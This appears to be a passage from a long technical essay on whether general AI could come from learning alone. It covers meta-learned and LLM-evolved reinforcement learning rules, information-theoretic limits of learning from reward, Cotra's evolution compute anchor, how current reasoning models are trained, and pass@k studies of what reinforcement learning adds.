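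A commenter suggested giving the system an external memory that it can read and write. Its weights would hold general reasoning skills, its memory would hold most of the facts, and engineers would update the weights every few days. Another commenter expected the inner algorithm to eventually change the weights itself, using a rule discovered during training. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a capable AI can go for days without changing its weights.

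One commenter replied directly to the concern about running speed, arguing that engineers can pick a network design that suits their hardware and training can then learn to use the operations that run fast on it. The commenter expected a slowdown of well under ten times for any algorithm people care about. The Sokoban planner fits this view, because its grid-shaped layers could extend many routes at once with little extra computation. AdA also partly supports it, since training made good use of attention once it was available. But people had to invent attention first, as Byrnes would expect.

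The same commenter agreed that progress in learning to learn had been disappointing, and had therefore raised their estimate for the fully automatic approach from around 10²⁸ operations to around 10³³. They still thought the approach could work.

### Learning rules that nobody wrote

Byrnes supported his argument by claiming that people had invented every known learning algorithm and that automated search had discovered none. Strictly speaking, this was already untrue. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) started from empty programs, changed them at random and kept those that did best on given tasks. On simple problems, it found neural networks trained by gradient descent. On image classification, it also found a technique similar to dropout, which prevents networks from memorising their data, and learning rates that shrink over time. These results are striking for random changes to code, but researchers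 already knew all of these techniques.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) went further by searching for a whole update rule, including what the agent should predict. Byrnes allowed that there might be exceptions but said he knew of none with leading results. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) similarly reported that attempts to discover reinforcement learning algorithms with very little built-in structure had so far failed. The researchers on that project searched within a family of methods that includes PPO, then studied the function they had found and wrote a short formula based on it so that people could understand the final algorithm.

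In 2025, a DeepMind team published a much stronger exception in *Nature*. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project's web page, explain how they discovered a rule called DiscoRL:

1. Each agent has a network that chooses actions and also produces extra predictions with no assigned meaning.
2. A second network, the meta-network, receives the agent's outputs and rewards and determines how the agent should change its policy and predictions. Its weights are random at first, so the agents learn nothing useful.
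3. Many agents train at once in different games, all using the same meta-network.
4. The computer measures how well the agents perform and calculates a meta-gradient, the direction in which to change the meta-network's weights so that agents trained with it do better.
5. The process repeats until the meta-network has become a good learning rule, which can then train new agents in other games.

Byrnes had worried that an outer algorithm would get too little information from each trial. A meta-gradient eases this problem by giving a direction of change for every weight in the meta-network, instead of one score for a whole lifetime of learning. Because it used a meta-gradient, the outer algorithm was neither evolution nor ordinary model-free reinforcement learning.

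Oh and colleagues discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, then tested it on two new collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They discovered a second version, Disco103, using the Atari games and both of these collections. They tested both versions on Sokoban, the survival game Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack. They report that DiscoRL beat or competed with the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks. The rule also worked for agents with many more weights than those used to discover it, and it improved as the team added more varied games. Some of the extra predictions came to indicate when large rewards were coming or how random the policy would soon be.

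An automated search has produced a learning rule that rivals the best human designs, and the rule is a network rather than a short formula. This refutes the observation in its original form, but not the broader prediction that people will do most of the design. People still chose the agents' networks, decided that agents would learn by gradient descent on a loss (a measure of error), and wrote the method for calculating meta-gradients.

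The search also took a lot of compute. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same procedure, reports that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores. The agents had lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps, which is practical in Atari but would be much less practical for an AI that needs months of real experience before anyone can tell whether it learns well.

### Language models that propose the mutations

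Random changes usually break a computer program. Deleting one variable from a training program can stop it from running, whereas a network with slightly different weights still does roughly the same thing. Newer systems therefore use a pretrained language model to make the changes. They store a collection of programs with their scores and prompt the model with one or two good ones to write an improved version. They then run and score the new program, and add it to the collection if its score is high enough.

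Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this type. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, a summary on a course provider's website, describes how DeepMind used it to improve learning algorithms for games with hidden information. One result was a new variant of regret minimisation, in which a player gradually shifts towards actions that would have done better in the past. The summary calls the new mechanisms non-intuitive and better than leading existing methods, but doesn't give enough detail to judge how large the improvement is.

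Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, used this approach to look for unfamiliar learning rules. They prohibited actor-critic methods, temporal-difference learning and any other training on an agent's own value estimates. GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5 Opus rewrote one part of a rule at a time or combined two rules. They tested every candidate rule in 25 complete training runs, five in each of five simple environments. A search lasted ten generations, each taking about 30 hours on four GPUs.

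The two winning rules did well in some environments and badly in others. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, they scored about −106 and −109, compared with −128 for PPO. They also more than doubled the standard algorithms' scores in a swimming task that was not part of the search. But in a walking task they scored 1,604 and 1,298, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling robots, scored 4,595. These figures are for the best policy seen at any time during training, which makes the new rules look better than they were, because their performance often fell later.

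Both winning rules learn a model of the environment and use it to look a few steps ahead during training. One plans with the model and trains the policy to imitate the plans, somewhat as AlphaZero does with its tree search. The search excluded the usual model-free methods and produced model-based ones instead. Sygkounas and colleagues concede that the rules are new combinations of known mechanisms, not fundamentally new ways of learning.

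The choice of language model made a large difference. Under the same selection procedure, rules from GPT-5.2 reached fitness scores of 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from Claude reached 0.37 to 0.47. A good part of the design therefore seems to come from the language model, whose training text included decades of research on reinforcement learning.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) relies more openly on human work, because its evolution starts from SAC. The evolved versions improved on the project's own SAC baseline by a median of 39.8 percent across 17 tasks. The gains ranged from about 1 percent in a four-legged walking task to several hundredfold in a pushing task, where SAC scored almost nothing and the evolved version's results varied enormously.

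| Work | What the automated search found | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoML-Zero* | Complete learning programs, starting from empty ones | The available operations, the tasks and the evolutionary procedure |
| Oh and colleagues | What agents predict and how they learn from it | The agents' networks, gradient descent, the meta-gradient method and the games |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | Code for the learning rule | The policy network, the optimiser, the training loop and a language model trained on human text |
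| *RLDISCOVER* | Improvements to SAC | SAC itself and a language model trained on human text |

*AutoML-Zero* comes closest to relying on learning alone, but it only rediscovered known methods on small problems. The later projects produced more useful rules but had more human knowledge built in. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, write that hardly anyone had compared the ways of searching for such rules, so it is too early to say which will scale best.

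Evolution guided by a language model is a poor example of the route Christiano had in mind. It selects programs by score, but a model trained on human writing proposes them. It also makes learned search harder to distinguish from programmed search. If a language model writes a tree search and selection keeps it, no person programmed that search, but it is just as explicit as one a person might have written.

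### Algorithms that generate AI

Jeff Clune, who worked on evolving large networks in 2017, wants to automate much more than the learning rule. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts the "manual AI approach", in which people build a general AI out of parts they have designed, with an AI-generating algorithm that learns to produce one. Such an algorithm would have to learn the architecture of the networks, the rule by which they learn, and the environments in which they train. Clune thinks either approach could produce general AI first and that researchers should pursue both.

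The commenter who brought up the Bitter Lesson also thought Byrnes should have addressed Clune's programme. Byrnes's conditions describe it well, since an outer algorithm would do most of the design. DiscoRL automates the second of Clune's three parts, and AdA's choice of training tasks automates some of the third. *GREMLIN* combines the two by using a procedure like DiscoRL's to learn a rule from randomly generated games. But it is a small experiment compared with DiscoRL, since its agents live for at most a million steps and receive short lists of numbers instead of images.

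The environments matter because an agent stops learning from a fixed set of tasks once it has mastered them. Researchers in open-ended evolution hope for a process that keeps producing new challenges, as life on Earth did. When one species becomes faster, for example, its predators and competitors face a harder problem without anyone writing a new task. AdA's 25 billion tasks are varied, but they all come from one generator with fixed kinds of objects and rules.

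Aaron Walsman, Joseph Bejjani and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute have even removed the reward. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes their simulated worlds, one of which is a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares with 10,000 agents. Each agent has a small neural network and needs food and water to survive. Agents that gather enough can reproduce, and random mutations alter their offspring's networks. The agents share one world and no one scores them, which makes this the kind of evolution that Taylor doubted ALBA could handle.

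In worlds where food and water were far apart, agents with a sense of direction evolved to make long trips between the sea and the land. Better sensors also affected whether agents evolved to attack each other over resources. The size of the world was just as important, because in small worlds useful behaviour sometimes appeared and then died out through bad luck or harmful mutations, while larger populations had time to recover.

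These abilities are still very modest, and Walsman says the project isn't meant to provide a new way of engineering AI in the near term. It has also provided little evidence so far about whether evolution can discover a learning rule. Agents change only through mutation, so they mainly evolved inherited behaviour, such as walking inland for food, rather than an ability to learn during a lifetime. Walsman wants to know what it takes to evolve something as clever as an octopus or a bird, and whether that requires an enormous world or just a small, well-designed one.

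## What learning from a score costs

How large an evolving world must be, or how long a reinforcement learner must practise, depends partly on how much information each attempt can provide. Information theory sets an upper limit on this amount, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

### Bits per attempt

If a policy succeeds with probability p and learns only whether it passed or failed, each attempt provides on average at most

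H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits. When success is a coin flip, this is exactly 1 bit. When the chance of success is 1 percent, a success is surprising and provides 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 end in a failure that was almost certain anyway and provides 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08 bits. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for five seconds of work and five months.

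The limit explains why learning the earlier maze, which had twenty junctions with two exits each, took so many runs when only the complete route was rewarded. Identifying the right route takes 20 bits, and a run with random turns provides only about 0.00002 bits. Rewarding each correct turn provides a full bit for every new choice.

Evolution faces a similar limit, because each copy of the network returns only one total score. A detailed score can carry more information than a pass or fail, but not much more. An evolution strategy that ranks thirty copies gets at most 108 bits from the ranking, or 3.6 bits per copy, whether the copies have a thousand weights or a billion.

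### A comparison with predicting text

A network that learns to predict text is given the right answer after every token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares this with reinforcement learning. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a network can learn at most that much from each token at the start of training. Later it can predict much of the text from context, and Ord estimates that each token then provides about 3 bits.

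| Feedback | Most information per token |
|---|---|
| The correct next token, for most of pretraining | About 3 bits |
| Pass or fail after 10,000 tokens, 50 percent success | 0.0001 bits |
| Pass or fail after 10,000 tokens, 1 percent success | 0.000008 bits |
| Pass or fail after 1 million tokens, 50 percent success | 0.000001 bits |

Ord based his figure of 10,000 tokens on DeepSeek-R1, whose first version used about 12,000 to solve an AIME problem. His figure of a million is a guess for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. He concludes that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

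Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested a consequence of this argument. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a network's own weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If reinforcement learning provides very little information, a tiny set should be enough to store it. The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA, with 3 million weights, did as well as training the whole network. When models were instead trained to imitate large sets of written answers, small LoRAs fell behind after a while, apparently because they could not store any more information.

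By the same count, the 5.3 million solutions that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote in training provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Its base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which at Ord's 3 bits each is about 44 trillion bits. The reinforcement learning therefore provided at most an eight-millionth as much information as pretraining, but it used 3.75 percent as much computation, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

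### Few bits, but useful ones

Those 660 kilobytes nevertheless raised the model's accuracy on the AIME from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Ord warns that his figures are only upper limits and that some information is more useful than other information. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely is.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post by a writer who at first agreed with Ord, develops this into an explanation. Predicting text provides many bits about which word comes next, but most are irrelevant to solving a particular problem, whereas the one bit a reward provides is about what people want. The post's main evidence, for which it cites no experiment, is that models improve less when they learn to imitate their own successful answers, token by token, than when they learn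 from rewards for those answers. If this is right, the number of bits is a poor measure of what training achieves.

The pretrained model also needs few bits because it already knows most of the methods it needs. Choosing one of eight known methods takes only three bits, however complicated the methods are. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, both before and after reinforcement learning. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, so the model had mostly concentrated on some of the methods it already used. In 12.7 percent of answers, the trained model used a method that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to that question, though the method might have appeared in a larger sample.

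This defence of reinforcement learning doesn't help Christiano's route much. The blog post concedes that rewards can't feasibly teach a network language from scratch, since that takes far too many bits. It also suggests that the agents that learned games from scratch had small networks because rewards supplied too little information to make larger ones useful. Ord thinks the shortage will mainly affect breadth. In his view, reinforcement learning can produce great skill at the tasks people choose to train, but not the many unplanned abilities that came with pretraining.

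### Richer feedback

A finer score can carry more information. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a mark from 1 to 10 provides at most 3.3 bits and a 16-bit number at most 16, while feedback on every token of a 1,024-token answer could provide about 17,600. These figures are limits on what the feedback could contain, and a model may learn less from it. Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from even a 32-bit score.

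Someone also has to know which steps were good. In the maze, the builders can check each turn against the correct route, but DeepSeek's team found no reliable way to score the steps of an argument. If another language model provides the feedback, the information comes from the human text that model was trained on, so the system is no longer learning from a score alone.

With a value function, such as a critic or the estimates in Q-learning, the robot can learn more from the same rewards, because it can learn from reaching a promising junction even if the run never reaches the exit. Language models gain less from a value function because, unless a model is using tools, each step only adds the token it has just written to the text, which gives it no new information about the world. That may be one reason GRPO can work without a critic.

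### Long tasks with one reward at the end

Learning from a score is less efficient on long tasks because each attempt takes more computation and success is rarer, as there are more chances to go wrong. These two effects multiply. Suppose a policy gets each step right 95 percent of the time and one mistake ruins the task. It completes a ten-step task 60 percent of the time and learns 0.97 bits per attempt. It completes a hundred-step task only 0.6 percent of the time and learns 0.05 bits per attempt, which is almost 190 times less information per step. Policy-gradient estimates also become noisier as the number of steps grows. Ord cites Steve Newman's point that a model practising on month-long projects would learn only one bit a month.

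A curriculum, which is a series of tasks of increasing difficulty, keeps the success rate near the middle. The builders could start the robot at the last of the twenty junctions, where it has a 50 percent chance of finding the exit. Once it finds the exit reliably, they could start it one junction further back. The robot would then face only one unfamiliar choice at a time and could learn the whole route in a few dozen runs, even with no reward before the exit. A curriculum requires tasks that people or a program can grade by difficulty, as the procedure that chose AdA's training tasks did. Khatri and colleagues made training more effective with a simpler version, in which the model stopped practising any problem it had solved at least 90 percent of the time.

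In self-play the difficulty adjusts automatically, because an equally good opponent wins about half the time. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, needed about 160 million games to produce a network that beat world champions without search. If each result provides about one bit, that is some 20 megabytes of information. But self-play only works for contests, and a task like repairing a boiler has no opponent.

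Pretraining saves the most trial and error. DeepSeek's model could solve 15.6 percent of the AIME problems before any reinforcement learning, so the score for an attempt could already provide about 0.6 bits of information. A network with random weights that picks from 100,000 tokens has a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing any particular ten-token sequence, so it would almost certainly never earn a reward that depended on one. Developers now often add a stage of "mid-training" on examples that resemble the intended task, so that the model succeeds often enough to learn from its rewards. This is very effective, but the model then learns from examples instead of a score in the part of training where the score is least informative.

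### How returns grow with compute

Developers also want to know how much better a model gets when they spend more on reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. They measured how often a model solved new problems of the kind it was practising and fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the amount of computation and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Their best method had a B of about 2. With that value, using twice C_mid gives 80 percent of the gain, four times gives 94 percent and ten times gives 99 percent, so more computation soon adds very little.

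In their largest experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve they fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. In a separate comparison with other developers' methods, theirs had the highest ceiling, a success rate of 0.61. Three repeated runs of their method suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for such ceilings.

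This ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one method, so it is not a general limit on reinforcement learning. With an older method, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches raised it too. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the computation. Many other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. All these models had been pretrained, so the curve doesn't show how fast a network would improve starting from random weights.

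Newer work raises doubts about the shape of the curve. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its model Muse Spark rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, which implies no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-curve to two training runs, then continued the runs to nearly twice the computation. The two fits were almost identical over the original range. Beyond it, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics. A straight line over a short range may be the middle of an S-curve, and doubling the computation isn't enough to tell which it is.

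Even when progress follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, each equal improvement takes several times as much computation as the last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare more reinforcement learning with letting a model write more before it answers. He found that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning typically gave the same improvement as 100 times as much computation per answer. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Both points are fair, because the ratio comes from a few models made by one company, and better methods can change it, as shown by the different ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found.

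### The evolution anchor

None of these curves can tell anyone what it would cost to produce a complete AI from nothing but a score. The one known process that did something similar is natural selection. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it had used. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, compares the computation needed for a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world enormously, with several quantities from biology. One of these, the evolution anchor, is the total computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors and their populations since the first neurons. It is the product of three rough numbers:

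- About 10²¹ animals were alive at any time. Most were tiny, so she took the population of nematodes, which are small worms, as typical.
- Each nervous system performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second.
- This went on for about 10¹⁶ seconds, or several hundred million years.

The first two numbers give 10²⁵ FLOP per second, and multiplying that by the time gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10⁴⁵, which doesn't match Cotra's calculation.

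The estimate is too low in one important way, because it counts only the animals' nervous systems. Repeating evolution would also require simulating bodies, food, predators and weather. Even a crude simulation of a worm moving through soil would probably take more than 10,000 operations per second, so the environment could easily take more computation than the brains. Cotra acknowledges that simulating the environment would require far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game. The estimate also assumes that evolution on Earth was not unusually lucky.

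In other ways the figure is probably much too high. Selection often favoured traits such as disease resistance rather than intelligence, and most of those worms never faced a contest in which better reasoning would have helped. Engineers can score the abilities they want, stop hopeless trials early, and use gradients where nature had only mutations. Cotra therefore treats the figure as a rough upper bound and expects the actual requirement to be many orders of magnitude lower.

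Her other anchors show how much the estimate depends on what people have to repeat. For the lifetime anchor, she estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so growing up, which she counts as about 32 years or 10⁹ seconds, takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is 10¹⁷ times larger. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that the lifetime anchor assumes most of the computation goes into running the learning algorithm, whereas the evolution anchor assumes most of it goes into finding the initial brain and its learning algorithm. If people can write a good learning rule themselves, as Byrnes expects, they can skip much of that search.

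Cotra gave most weight to anchors between these two, which assume a neural network about as large as a brain. They estimate training computation by multiplying the computation per second of experience by the number of samples the network needs and by the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to find out whether a change was an improvement. The median estimate rises from about 10³¹ FLOP for horizons of seconds to about 10³⁸ for horizons of years, a factor of ten million for a network of the same size.

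### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejects forecasts of AI based on the amount of computation in biology. He argues that AI will not work the way biology does, so we can learn very little from that amount about when AI will arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents a series of imagined arguments with forecasters, starting with Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to discover entirely new methods long before they could afford to run the old ones on the scale that Cotra considered.

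Cotra's defenders reply that Yudkowsky mistakes a bound for a prediction that people will build AI by repeating evolution. Her argument is that if even such a wasteful method will become affordable by some date, AI will probably arrive by then, because any better method would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky would answer that such a loose bound, which researchers will predictably beat, is not much use for setting a date.

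Later events have partly supported both Cotra and Yudkowsky. Cotra's report gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The 2026 retrospective calls that date far too late and attributes the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make computation about 30 percent more effective each year, but Epoch estimates the actual improvement at about 200 percent. Yudkowsky was therefore right that her dates were too late, but the retrospective finds that progress came from more computation and steady improvements, without the new paradigm he expected.

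The evolution anchor is more relevant to Christiano's route than to AI in general. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against using evolution's compute to predict how much compute a different method would need. Artificial evolution is one of the methods in Christiano's route, so the anchor is a reasonable starting point for estimating how much compute a naive version might need. It is only a starting point because artificial evolution can be much more efficient than natural evolution.

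### Two hundred trillion times larger

As of September 2025, Epoch's largest published estimate for training a single model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach the anchor in log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log 5 ≈ 20.5 years, or early 2046. The table also shows a slower rate of 3.6 times a year, which is the 2026 retrospective's figure for growth in computing power, taken from Epoch.

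| Assumption | FLOP needed | Years at 5 times a year | Years at 3.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating the environment makes it 10,000 times as expensive | 10⁴⁵ | 26 | 33 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 20 | 26 |
| A thousandfold saving | 10³⁸ | 16 | 20 |
| A millionfold saving | 10³⁵ | 12 | 15 |

At the faster rate of fivefold growth a year, a thousandfold saving brings the date forward by only 4.3 years, because 5^4.3 is about 1,000. Large errors in the anchor therefore shift the date by a few years, as long as growth continues.

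Training computation can't keep growing fivefold a year for 20.5 years at anything like current prices. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and the price of computation halves every two years. After 20.5 years, a run would cost about $17 million trillion, more than 100,000 times what the world economy produces in a year. If growth instead stopped after ten years, the largest run would use about 5 × 10³³ FLOP. The evolution anchor would still be 20 million times larger, and even a thousandfold saving would leave it 20,000 times larger. Repeating evolution by brute force is therefore not a realistic plan. The route becomes affordable only if artificial evolution or reinforcement learning can work with many millions of times less computation than natural selection used, and nobody has shown how large a saving is possible.

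## What today's strongest systems are built from

The leading AI companies first train a network to predict human writing, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then use reinforcement learning to improve how it uses that knowledge. They have not tried to produce a complete AI from random weights using only a score for its behavior.

### The recipe

In 2016 Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, compared machine learning to a cake, with predictive learning as the cake itself, learning from labelled examples as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture from the online textbook RLHF Book, applies this comparison to language models. Pretraining on internet text is the bulk of the cake, fine-tuning on examples of good answers is the icing, and reinforcement learning is still the cherry. The lecture adds that for agents, which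 carry out long tasks on a computer, reinforcement learning may now take more of the computation than the small share the comparison suggests.

DeepSeek has published a full account of how it trained its reasoning models. Other leading companies say much less, so outsiders have to rely on journalists and guesswork. The right-hand column below draws on a news article, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, and a blog post, Byrnes's *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). OpenAI's statement about tools comes from The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

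| Part of the recipe | What developers have disclosed | What outsiders report or infer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human data | DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens | Other leading language models also get most of their knowledge this way |
| Imitating worked answers | DeepSeek used about 800,000 supervised samples for R1 | Companies still buy such data, probably including experts' written reasoning |
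| Reinforcement learning on checked tasks | DeepSeek rewarded matching answers and code that passed tests | This takes perhaps 20 percent of training compute, or even more than half |
| Reinforcement learning from judgements | DeepSeek used a learned helpfulness score for the last 400 steps | AI models increasingly give the feedback that people used to give |
| Long written reasoning | DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens | Other companies' models do this too, but their makers don't always release the text |
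| Repeated sampling | DeepSeek reported results for the most common of 16 answers | It is unclear how much commercial products rely on this |
| Tools | OpenAI used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks to train o3 for its Deep Research product | Developers now train models on computer use in general |

Some of these inferences are very weak. Byrnes first wrote that reinforcement learning might take more than half of all training compute, but couldn't remember where he had read it. He changed this to 20 percent after a commenter gave him that figure, which came from an AI. The only firm number is 3.75 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and that model dates from the beginning of 2025.

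The stages may also be less distinct than the table shows. One of Byrnes's commenters thinks companies have people give a model hints until it solves a problem, then delete the hints and train the model on what is left. The same commenter suspects models condense their own long solutions into short ones for later models to imitate. Both methods would combine a reward, human help and imitation in one step.

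### Why pretraining complicates the claim

Pretraining is learning, since a training procedure adjusts the weights and nobody programs search or logic into the network. But it is neither evolution nor model-free reinforcement learning, because the network learns from the right answer instead of acting and receiving a score.

Next-token prediction is much easier to learn through pretraining than through reinforcement learning. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct next token. Pretraining moves the weights along ∇ log p after every token. A reinforcement learner would have to guess a token and would receive a reward of 1 for a correct guess. Under REINFORCE, its average update would be p × ∇ log p, which points in the same direction but is smaller by a factor of p. If an untrained network assigns equal probability to 100,000 tokens, p is one in 100,000. The reinforcement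 learner would then need about 100,000 guesses to get its first reward, while pretraining learns from every token.

Pretraining also makes it harder to tell where an ability came from. A web page may contain a chess engine's analysis, a proof in Lean, or someone's account of planning a journey. A network that learns to plan from such pages has partly copied a skill that evolution, education or programmed search produced. Its success is therefore poor evidence that training on a score alone would have taught it to plan.

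The later stage fits Christiano's description better, because methods like GRPO are model-free reinforcement learning. *RL in Name Only?* disputes even this, arguing that when each action only adds to the model's own text, the problem becomes a degenerate case that doesn't really need reinforcement learning. The objection is weaker when a model browses the web or runs code, because it then has to respond to results it did not write.

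### Scoring the 2017 forecast

Christiano's forecast was about a complete AI, and researchers don't agree that anyone has built one, so the forecast can't be settled yet. But we can ask whether "learning alone" produced the strongest language models of 2025 and 2026, which are the nearest thing to a complete AI. That phrase can be read narrowly, as only evolution and model-free reinforcement learning, the methods Christiano named, or broadly, as any kind of learning.

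| Reading of "without search or logic" | Narrow meaning | Broad meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody programs either into the system | No, because of pretraining | Yes for DeepSeek-R1, and probably for others |
| Neither goes on inside the trained network | No | No, because the models try out approaches and draw inferences |
| The system can't use either as an outside tool | No | No for products with tools, yes for some models that work without them |

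The forecast looks good on the first reading and the broad meaning. DeepSeek-R1 has no tree search or logic engine, and its developers abandoned tree search after trying it in training. Taking the most common of 16 answers is a borderline case of programmed search, because people wrote the procedure. But it compares finished answers instead of looking through possible next steps, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did well on the AIME without it. Companies that keep their designs secret might use something closer to programmed search.

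The second reading is too strict, because a model that tries an approach, notices a contradiction and goes back to try another is searching, even if its builders didn't intend it to. Whether the third reading holds depends on the product. A model with a terminal can run a solver or proof checker that someone else wrote, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no such tool.

On the narrow meaning, the forecast looks poor on any reading, since every leading language model depends on pretraining. This counts against Christiano less than it might seem to, because he called the route "not particularly likely" and so expected something else to happen. He was also right to expect, in 2016, that reinforcement learning would be important for getting past human performance. He seems to have underestimated human data, but to have been right to doubt that a complete AI would need separate components for search and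 logic.

Reinforcement learning might give a pretrained model new abilities, or only make it use its existing abilities more often. How much of the resulting system's ability is due to reinforcement learning depends on which of these is true.

### What a base model can do with many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for the second possibility. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem in each attempt, its pass@1 is 1 percent, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92 percent. A large k therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

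"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics models were from the Qwen and Llama families and had between 7 and 32 billion weights. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

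Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer to 64 percent of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

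They also tested a model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1. It stayed well ahead of its base model even with many attempts, so imitating a stronger teacher did add something new. Six reinforcement learning algorithms performed similarly, and each left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They suggested that better exploration, more training or repeated interaction with an environment might overcome this limit.

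The improvement is useful because a base model that finds the right answer once in 200 attempts is little help unless somebody can recognise that answer among the 199 wrong ones.

### New abilities after more training

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 often falls under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but dispute what this means. Suppose a model solves a training problem in one of eight attempts, and its true success rate is also 1 in 8. Its pass@256 on that problem is then already within about one part in 10¹⁵ of 100 percent. More training on the problem can't noticeably raise that figure, but it can make the model concentrate on the solutions it already produces most often and lose rarer ones that other problems require.

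Researchers trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on the same problems 20 times. On two harder test sets, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more became unsolvable, so the total fell despite these gains. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

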